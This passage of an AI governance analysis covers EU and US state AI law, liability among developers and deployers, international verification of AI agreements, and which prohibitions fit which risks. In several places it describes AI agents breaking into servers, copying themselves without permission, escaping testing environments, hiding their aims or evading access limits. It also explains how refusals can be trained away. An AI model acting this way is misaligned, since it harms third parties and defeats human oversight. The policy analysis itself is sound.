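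A different test applies to general-purpose models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier may become the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier who cannot estimate the original computing power should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others.

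A threshold of one third of the original training compute is far too high to catch the changes that matter most for a capability ban. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore biological knowledge to their filtered models, they used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If each token took about the same amount of computing, the threshold would be about 600 times the computing they used.

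The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model still complies after a smaller change.

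### Developer duties in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 puts its safety duties only on "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

SB 53 addresses a model's behavior by imposing duties on its developer. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The developer must plan for such risks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days but within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

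SB 53 does not forbid any capability. A large developer has to publish a safety framework in which it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can penalize it for breaking that framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one can't be fined under that clause for failing to report.

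Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin in 2028 at the earliest and cover the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million and that only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so an injured person cannot sue under the law. The audit is an important improvement because it doesn't rely on the developer's own account of whether it kept its promises.

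In twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, Schwab and colleagues found 43 provisions on testing AI that apply to deployers and 40 that apply to providers. Only two legally binding testing provisions apply to model developers, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

### A state's own military and security use

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an intelligence agency shared such a system with the ordinary police, the Act would apply to the police work, because the system's purpose would no longer be exclusively national security. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

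These exemptions exist partly because EU countries have kept responsibility for their own national security and a state such as California has limited power over federal agencies. An army may also need to build a dangerous system to learn how to defend against it. But a government that forbids companies to have a capability and keeps it for itself creates a monopoly, and other countries would have as much reason to worry as before.

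The weapons conventions bound governments first. A treaty is probably the only effective way to forbid AI control over nuclear launches, since only states with nuclear weapons could break that rule. An AI treaty could still allow defensive work, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Open models with no one to answer for them

Providers cannot carry out some duties once a model's weights are public. The EU's ban on fake intimate images requires providers to correct misuse, but the provider of a downloadable model cannot change the copies that people already have.

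Suppose a hobbyist downloads an image model, removes its safeguards and uses it at home. The developer may have complied, if removing the safeguards counts as a significant technical modification. The hobbyist has used far too little computing power to become the model's provider under the Commission's indicator, and is not a deployer either. Sharing the altered model might not change the hobbyist's status, because the Act regulates supply "in the course of a commercial activity". SB 53 has a similar gap because it seems to cover only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold.

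Victims often discover abusive AI-generated images of themselves, so website hosts and national criminal law can deal with part of that problem. But nobody may notice that a hobbyist has restored a model's knowledge of pathogens, so the duty to prevent this has to fall on the developer before the model is published.

### Agents and three parties who blame each other

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI was the agent's developer, operator and user, but these are usually three different parties. For example, a software company might build an agent on another company's model, and a customer might ask it for a competitor's prices. If the agent breaks into the competitor's server to get them, the developer can say that the software company gave the agent unrestricted internet access. The software company can say that the developer's tests showed an agent that stayed within its instructions, and the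 customer can say that it only asked for prices.

All three may be telling the truth, and the competitor may be unable to prove otherwise because the other parties hold the logs. One solution is to make a single party, such as the software company that operated the agent, compensate the victim and then recover the cost from whoever was at fault. The EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information, technical access and other help. Similar agreements for agents could specify who tests the model, who limits its access and who keeps the records.

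Contracts alone would probably favor the developers. A small software company has little power to negotiate with OpenAI or Google, so those developers could use their terms to pass all the liability on to it. The law would have to set some duties that a contract cannot transfer.

### The case for placing the duty on developers

There are few developers, so a regulator can supervise them. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but even 200 models are far easier to check than millions of users. A more serious problem with any compute limit is that a model below it may eventually be just as dangerous.

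Developers can also test a model before anyone else has it, and they can change it. Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, although the images may appear anywhere. If deployers had this duty instead, thousands of companies would have to repeat the same tests, most of them without access to the model's weights.

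The main objection is that developers don't know what people will do with a general-purpose model, or which tools they will connect to it. A developer liable for every misuse would have good reason to refuse virologists and security researchers along with criminals. This is a strong argument against such liability, but not against requiring developers to test for known dangers and reduce them.

### The case for placing it on deployers and users

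Deployers and users choose what an AI system is used for. An employer knows whether it is using AI to read workers' emotions, but the company that sold it a general-purpose model may not. Deployers also decide what an AI agent can access. Most governments can regulate deployers more easily than developers, because deployers are usually local and often already answer to a regulator, such as a bank supervisor. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that enforcing rules against leading developers is politically fragile, and that countries without such developers can achieve more by governing how people use AI.

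But a hospital that buys an AI assistant cannot examine the model or remove a dangerous ability from it. It can limit the assistant's access to patient records, but cannot find out whether the assistant would attack another company's server under unusual conditions. Penalties also have limited effect on users who intend serious harm. Someone planning to release a virus is unlikely to worry about a fine, and could never compensate the victims.

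Each party's duties should depend on what it can control. Developers should be responsible for a model's abilities and for any tendencies that reasonable testing would have revealed. Deployers should be responsible for the access they give the model and for monitoring it, and users for what they ask it to do. These duties should overlap where the harm is severe, so that one party's mistake doesn't leave everyone unprotected. The EU's ban on fake intimate images already does this for companies. It applies separate tests to providers and deployers, so neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

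## Could rival states check each other's compliance?

A government that gave up a dangerous kind of AI would want evidence that its rivals had done the same. Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules, is difficult between states that distrust each other because the inspected state may own the computers, employ the witnesses and write the records.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear material, in which inspectors must establish both that a state's declarations are true and that they leave nothing out. For AI, each state would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for, including the models it trained and ran. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, since checking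 smaller projects could mean intruding on ordinary companies and even home computers. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies it describes.

Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared computers do the work that the state says they did?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the same computers also do work that the state didn't declare?
4. Does the state have large clusters that it didn't declare?

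A state that wanted to cheat would do so wherever inspections were weakest. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden computing cluster. A careful violator would hide a cluster, so the overall chance of detection would be only about 20%.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues group the methods that might answer these questions into six layers. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so a state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the other five.

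| Layer | What inspectors would observe | What it needs | How ready it is | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Tamper-resistant chips that both sides trust | Early versions are on sale but probably insecure | Exploiting or planting a flaw in the chip |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined, and redesigned hardware for full coverage | Needs more research | Encrypting the data, or using connections the taps don't reach |
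| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus reruns of declared work | Sensors, and a separate cluster for the reruns | Needs more research | Keeping the violation within the margin of error, or faking results |
| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Regular contact with staff, protection and perhaps rewards | Could start soon | Using a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Access to staff, and agreed limits on the questions | Could start soon | Staff who lie convincingly |
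| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted signals and hacking reveal | Capable agencies, but no cooperation from the rival | Already in use | Secrecy and counterintelligence |

Security features built into chips would give inspectors the most direct view of what the chips run. A fecalled secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. Several chip makers have built or announced the necessary features, and AISI has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

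But researchers with small budgets have often broken such protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in a chip after making it, and replacing four million advanced chips would cost about $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed or built.

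Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because a simple device is easier for both sides to examine than an advanced chip and can be attached to chips already in use. A network tap would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, but engineers would have to redesign the hardware that links the chips before taps could cover all of that data. A power meter shows roughly how hard the chips worked, but not what they computed. Inspectors would therefore also rerun random portions of the declared work on computers they trusted, to see whether the results matched.

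Sampling is much better at catching large lies than small ones. If 1% of the portions were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, checking 300 random portions would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would be about 3%. Power readings have a similar limit. A 5% error on a cluster of 100,000 chips would leave the work of 5,000 chips unexplained, enough for a project that Baker and colleagues would count as large.

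Interviews with staff may reveal things that instruments can't. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, and many of them would probably have noticed a serious violation. Inspectors could meet all relevant staff regularly, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. However, a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely, which will become easier as AI does more of the research. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

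If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. In practice the failures would overlap, since a small loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. The layers also support each other, because tampering with chips or sensors takes specialists, any of whom might talk.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but violators could probably get around its technical layers until research makes substantial progress. States that signed an agreement now would have to rely mainly on witnesses and spies.

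### How checkable is each kind of rule?

The table compares the kinds of rule by what inspectors would have to see, starting with the easiest to check.

| Kind of rule | What inspectors would need | Checking what a rival declares | Finding what it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | Chips, power supplies and buildings | Feasible, because inspectors can count chips and measure power | Feasible for large clusters, which take up space and need many suppliers |
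| Capability | The model, and freedom to draw out everything it can do | Partly feasible, because a successful test is proof but a failed one is not | Difficult, because a trained model is only a set of files |
| Behavior | Proof that the tested system is the one in service, and records of what it does | Partly feasible for a large service, though samples miss rare acts | Difficult, because a few machines can run a copy in private |
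| Use | Access to a rival's army, police, spies and citizens | Rarely feasible, because a record of computation doesn't show its purpose | Very difficult, unless the use has visible victims |

Computing power is the easiest input to AI to check because advanced AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. A cap on the number of chips a state owns would be the simplest limit to check, because inspectors would only have to look for undeclared clusters, not find out what the chips did. They could, for example, trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Tracing chips that companies have already sold would be harder. A state could hide a data center from satellites by putting it underwater, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

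These advantages disappear at small scale. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and about 50 high-end gaming chips have that much computing power. Inspectors who could find a hidden data center would have little chance of finding a room full of gaming computers. Computing power is also only a stand-in for danger, so proving that a state kept to a cap would not prove that its models are safe.

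To check compliance with a capability rule, inspectors would need the rival's model, the tools it uses and permission to retrain it, because they could otherwise miss an ability. A state could also hand over a weaker model, so inspectors would have to link the one they received to a declared training run, for example by rerunning parts of the training.

Under a behavior rule, a state could show inspectors a careful agent and deploy a reckless one. Inspectors couldn't rule this out by questioning a public version, because the company might recognize them and treat them differently, and a military agent has no public version. Signed records from secure chips could show which model produced a given output. Without such records, inspectors could pick real outputs at random and check whether the declared model reproduces them.

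Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the necessary records would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model. But the records might contain medical data or state secrets, so the researchers suggest storing them only briefly or storing only a small sample. A small sample would probably miss rare acts. If an agent broke into one foreign computer in a month, inspectors who saw a random 1% of its records would have only a 1% chance of seeing the break-in.

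Use rules are the hardest to check because they depend on what people are trying to achieve. A state could use AI to write attack software to test its own networks, and the computation might look the same if it intended to attack a rival. To confirm that a government was not using AI for mass surveillance, foreign inspectors would have to examine its police and intelligence services, which few governments would allow. Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, so a forbidden weapon might never use a cluster large enough for anyone to monitor.

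Compliance with any prohibition is hard to verify because it means proving that something did not happen. A duty to act is easier to check. If a treaty required a particular safety test on every declared model, inspectors could confirm that the test took place without searching for hidden computers, unless they suspected an undeclared model.

### Guarantees about what AI can or will do

Patell and Guest describe two guarantees the United States might offer its rivals. It could guarantee that its AI systems lacked the capabilities to threaten a rival's survival, or that they would refuse to use such capabilities even if their operators asked.

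The researchers see serious problems with both capability and behavior prohibitions. Under a capability prohibition, a developer would have to remove or suppress dangerous abilities that came with general ones, and a model that could not design weapons might still do research that made new weapons possible. Under a behavior prohibition, the United States would have to show that a model refused on the day of the inspection and that nobody had retrained it since, because retraining can remove refusals.

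Models also help build their successors, so a guarantee about one model would mean little unless it covered the next. Patell and Guest discuss training each model to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They warn that this could make mistakes in the models' goals much harder to correct, or lock in badly chosen principles.

Rivals would also have to believe that the United States had no secret AI systems. To rule them out, foreign inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the country.

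A public pledge would be much simpler. A president could promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A state that AI had made dominant might also stop caring what other governments thought.

Complete proof may not be necessary, however. Patell and Guest argue that rivals are unlikely to be certain that AI can make a country dominant, or that the United States would abuse such power. Weaker evidence might therefore dissuade them from attacking first. By the same reasoning, imperfect inspections may be acceptable in arms control if a hidden violation would bring only a small advantage, but not if it could decide a war.

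### Testing without revealing the skill

Testing a model for a dangerous skill can spread that skill. Questions about making a pathogen more harmful reveal what the test writers consider important, and a successful answer may amount to instructions. If inspectors show the developer the questions in advance, the developer can train the model to fail them. The inspected state also has to worry that inspectors will steal the model.

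One possible solution is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips. The inspectors encrypt their questions and the rival encrypts its model, so that only one program, which both sides have examined, can use them. The program runs the test inside the chip and reports only whether the model passed. A single yes or no is too little data to leak the model's weights, which fill terabytes. The sides could also run the test on a small cluster that they guard together, with one controlling the machines and the other checking everything that leaves the building.

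A fixed list of questions with a one-word result protects secrets well, but it is a poor way to discover everything a model can do, because good testers change their approach in response to what they see. Human testers who read the model's answers would learn more, including things the rival wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the testing and then have their memories erased, although it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

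The tests that states would accept most readily also provide the weakest evidence that a model lacks an ability. Even a pass-or-fail result may be sensitive. If a model failed an agreed test by showing cyberattack skills, the rival would learn that such skills were achievable and that the other side had them.

The two sides would also have to decide how much to reveal about the inspection methods. Publishing them would let outside experts find weaknesses and help both governments trust the results, but it would also help anyone planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret. A neutral inspectorate might reassure both governments that nobody was stealing their models, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

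### The talks between the United States and China

In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI risks but had not agreed on any inspections. At a summit in Beijing in May, they had agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A second summit, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

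*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that calls the two countries' talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese text that calls them an "AI" dialogue. The American term is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to systems far beyond human ability. This difference is harmless in an announcement but would cause trouble in a treaty that banned superintelligence.

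Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before a third summit in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A capability ban would need tests that both sides accepted, and this exchange could be a start, though it would not let either government inspect the other's models.

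After that summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, he also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version is much narrower because it would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone.

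The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for AI to remain "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

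Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had warned about this problem in September. He proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. His proposal came out of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which The Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposal.

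An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is "involved" in the decision, and so is one who spends an hour checking each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Even if "involved" were defined, the evidence of compliance would be inside military command systems that neither country would want to open to the other.

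The incident channel is more limited but may be easier to use. In November its details were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Jiang had proposed a military hotline, through which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorized before its rival treated it as an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is useful, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. A hotline also provides no proof that an explanation is true, so a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident.

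Inspections seem unlikely soon. Three days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The chip restrictions could also make verification harder. If China comes to rely on its own chips, American companies' sales records will be less useful for estimating its computing power.

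### Can use rules work without inspectors?

Some use rules might not need inspections, because a rival would notice a breach or could answer it in kind. The Geneva Protocol relied on this, and a promise not to use AI against power grids might too. A blackout is easy to notice, and neither government would have to open its laboratories before signing. A duty to answer calls on an incident hotline would work the same way, since a state would know at once if its rival stopped answering and could stop answering too.

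But a visible effect does not always reveal a breach. Observers can see that a missile has hit a building, but not whether a person approved the strike. A blackout may come from an AI system, a human hacker or a faulty transformer. Even if investigators trace it to a foreign AI system, they may not know whether that system malfunctioned or followed its operators' instructions. Baker and colleagues warn that outside signs of a violation may appear only after it has caused harm or given the violator an unfair advantage.

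Retaliation in kind doesn't suit every rule. If a government used AI to watch its own citizens, another government would gain nothing by doing the same to its own people. If one country let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, a rival that did the same would make an accidental war more likely.

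## Which kind of prohibition suits which risk?

Retaliation can enforce some use rules, but it doesn't protect people from surveillance by their own government. A prohibition has to fit the way a harm arises, and writers on AI commonly distinguish three ways that harms arise.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, began with the two kinds of risk that dominated discussion at the time, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as making a fake video to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They argued that this division leaves out structural risk, in which a technology changes incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

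Europe's railroads before the First World War may have contributed to harm even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. Train schedules interlocked, so governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Many people argue that this pressure helped bring about the war, but historians still dispute how much it mattered.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow, as when an AI system suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

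### Where the classes overlap

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace this apparent accident to commercial pressure. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, which makes it meaningless to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

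In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to using the word "accident" for dangers that developers could foresee. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he writes. In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that newcomers need a simple way to distinguish intended disasters from unintended ones. Rohin Shah thought that "structural", rather than "accident", was the word that excused people, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault.

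A comment under the *Clarifications* post offers a finer scale from law, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to unforeseeable accidents. Most use bans cover only the intent end of this scale. Engineers who switch off a brake to impress a new chief executive don't intend a death, so a ban on using cars to kill people would not apply to them, but a rule that the car must brake would apply regardless of their state of mind.

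A risk's class indicates its cause most reliably for misuse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in the literature, records who or what causes each risk and whether they do so intentionally. In its entries on malicious use, the cause is consistently people acting on purpose. In entries on discrimination and false information, it is generally an AI system acting unintentionally, but several other groups of entries have no consistent cause. A risk's class is therefore not enough to determine which prohibition suits it.

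### Five questions for choosing a rule

These questions are more useful:

1. Can anyone undo the harm?
2. How many people or organizations could cause it?
3. Would someone notice a breach in time to act?
4. Does the harm require a person to intend it?
5. Does legitimate work need the same skill?

For most risks, Google DeepMind recommends "observe and mitigate", a strategy in which developers release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and then tighten the safeguards. The company considers this inadequate for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had to rule out by calculation, in advance, that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

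*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. It calculates the expected harm from an AI agent's decision by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and how widely people feel it. An operator can review actions, reverse the damage or prevent harm by taking away the agent's means of causing it. In the model, no amount of review or reversal can replace prevention if the harm is irreversible. This follows from the premise that neither reduces irreversible harm, so the model clarifies the argument but does not test it.

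Rules that apply before release are better suited to irreversible harm. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably foresee harms that emerge only when people use a system, so governments also need rules for what happens after release.

The number of possible culprits matters because deterrence rarely works on everyone. Suppose 1,000 people could each cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying over a decade. The chance that at least one tries is about 63%. If a law deterred nine in ten attempts, the chance would still be almost 10%. With five possible culprits, the chance would be 0.5% even without the law.

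A breach may also go unnoticed until it is too late. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a developer can see its model help with a weapon but not the attack that follows elsewhere. The paper proposes that authorities act before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. It cites as precedent the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. By contrast, California's safety law and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm.

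Intent determines whether a use ban has anyone to deter, and the overlap with legitimate work determines how much a capability ban costs.

### Four risks and four kinds of rule

The answers differ sharply for four of the risks that people most often want to prohibit.

| Question | Engineered pandemic | Agent that copies itself without permission | Mass surveillance by a government | Military escalation driven by competition |
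|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes, while its operator can find every copy | Partly | No, once a war starts |
| Who could cause it? | Potentially many people | Anyone running a capable agent | One government in each country | A few rival states together |
| Noticed in time? | Probably not | Perhaps, on monitored computers | Often late, because governments can hide it | Warning signs, but no clear breach |
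| Intent required? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same skill in legitimate work? | Yes, in vaccine research | Yes, in running servers | Yes, in ordinary image and text analysis | Yes, in defense and intelligence |

The next table rates each kind of rule for the same risks.

| Risk | Capability | Behavior | Use | Input or process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Strong | Useful while a company controls the model | Weak | Useful for rare data, weak for compute |
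| Self-copying agent | Useful as a trigger for containment | Strong | Weak | Useful |
| Mass surveillance | Weak | Useful if the government rents its AI | Strong | Useful for personal data |
| Military escalation | Partial, if rivals accept it together | Partial | Partial | Partial, if rivals accept it together |

A use ban would cover an engineered pandemic, since an attacker has to intend one, but it would add little because treaties and criminal laws already forbid the attack. According to The Future Society, several participants in the Athens Roundtable wanted courts to interpret existing weapons treaties as covering AI, partly because new treaties might be weaker. That could clarify states' obligations to each other, but it would not stop a lone attacker.

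A capability rule is stronger because it binds a small number of developers before anyone can ask an AI for help. Google DeepMind considers biological research riskier than chemical, radiological or nuclear research because attackers have a large advantage over defenders, diseases spread, and the work is relatively easy to start. It also says it is very uncertain how much AI adds to the danger. A capability rule would mainly burden vaccine researchers, who would need an exception for vetted users.

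A behavior rule can stop a hosted model from helping with a biological attack, but it fails if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. Limits on access to unpublished experiments could slow an attacker. A compute cap would do less because someone could still train a small model on biology alone.

An AI agent could copy itself without anyone intending it to, so a use ban would apply only if a person ordered the copying. A behavior rule prohibits unauthorized self-copying and still lets an operator run as many authorized copies as it likes. The rule can work while the harm is reversible. A company can delete a copy on its own server, but it may never find one on a stranger's computer. Athens participants warned that once a system can hide its aims or secure its own survival, there could soon be no time left to intervene.

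A flat ban on the ability to self-replicate would cover many agents that legitimately manage servers. A better rule would require developers to contain any model that tests show could replicate itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". Türk treats the escape as evidence of a capability that should be forbidden, but that evidence comes only after the system has escaped.

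Process rules can reduce the opportunity for harm. Athens participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial or cloud services. They also recognized that this could fail, since a capable model might exploit a backdoor or persuade a person to act for it.

**Mass surveillance.** The capabilities involved, such as recognizing faces and searching text, are too common to ban. The same camera software can find a lost child or a protester, and only the purpose differs. One Athens proposal would therefore forbid using AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, including by converting existing public cameras to that purpose.

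A use rule is weak here because the likely offender is the government, which also runs the police. It works only where courts, journalists or opposition politicians can hold the government to its own law. Participants noted that enforcement would be hardest in non-democratic states, where people may need the rule most. A refusal built into a commercial model would help if a police force rented that model, but not if the state had trained its own.

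Limits on data are a useful second defense. A state that has never assembled a database of faces or private messages needs time to create one, and its citizens may notice. Athens participants also wanted regulators to reject good intentions as a justification for collecting data about whole populations. This makes the rule easier to apply, because an investigator who finds a database doesn't have to prove what officials meant to do with it.

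### Why structural risks fit badly

Military escalation is the hardest case because a war can begin without anyone breaking a rule. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to believe that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could undermine that belief by combining data to locate hidden missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its weapons might then strike first in a crisis. The fighting might not involve AI, and no system would have malfunctioned.

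Competition also makes it hard for one side to hold back. Suppose each of two rivals would most like to be the only one with automated defenses and would least like to be the only one without them, but both would rather keep human checks together than drop them together. In this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate. A rule that binds only one government leaves it exposed and does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than who set it off.

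Use rules cover the last steps toward war. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But human control offers little protection if the people deciding trust software that misreads an adversary's move. A behavior rule could forbid a system from attacking without an order, but it would not stop frightened leaders from giving the order too soon.

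Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural risks often require collective rules. Governments would have to agree on the problem and where to draw the line, be able to monitor compliance, and have a credible way to punish violations. They cite two treaties that worked at least for a time, and both suggest how a prohibition might address a structural risk.

- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against missiles, because strong defenses would have made each side doubt its ability to retaliate. An AI treaty might similarly limit systems that track a rival's nuclear submarines. Both sides would have to give up the ability together, and verification would be difficult.
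- The Montreal Protocol limited how much each country could produce of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. No single spray can caused the damage, but governments could measure the total. Limits on military computing power might work in a similar way, though computing power is a much poorer measure of the danger of war.

Slower structural risks are even harder to prohibit. Google DeepMind mentions a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic decisions. One town letting an AI system draft its budget would harm nobody, but if most governments did so and lost the staff who could do the work, nobody could say exactly when the harm occurred. A ban on fully automated decisions might preserve some human judgment, but officials could still approve whatever the system proposed.

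### Catastrophes first or human rights first?

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit catastrophic capabilities first. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges them to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", because experts warn that AI will become increasingly hard to control. Under the five questions, this is an argument from irreversibility, since a parliament can end a surveillance program by banning it but cannot end an epidemic that way.

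Human rights groups usually start with prohibitions on uses. Global Partners Digital describes the erosion of human agency as "not a distant risk but a present reality". Its red lines cover "harms that are inherent to a system's purpose and where no safeguard is sufficient". It also argues that these prohibitions create no new duties, because international law already protects privacy and equality. Governments could therefore act without first agreeing on how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

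Both arguments are sound for the risks they address. The weakness of the human rights argument is that a system with a harmless purpose, such as a biology model built for medicine, can also be dangerous. The weakness of the catastrophic argument is that waiting also does harm. People whom a government has already imprisoned cannot get those years back, and surveillance may help that government stay in power.

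The dispute affects which laws count as progress. Schwab and colleagues found that nine of the twelve surveillance prohibitions in their dataset fit none of the six risk domains that the Global Call's workshops agreed on. Eight of the nine come from Article 5 of the EU AI Act. A negotiator who started from the six domains would therefore overlook some of the strongest existing law, although the campaign does list mass surveillance among its examples.

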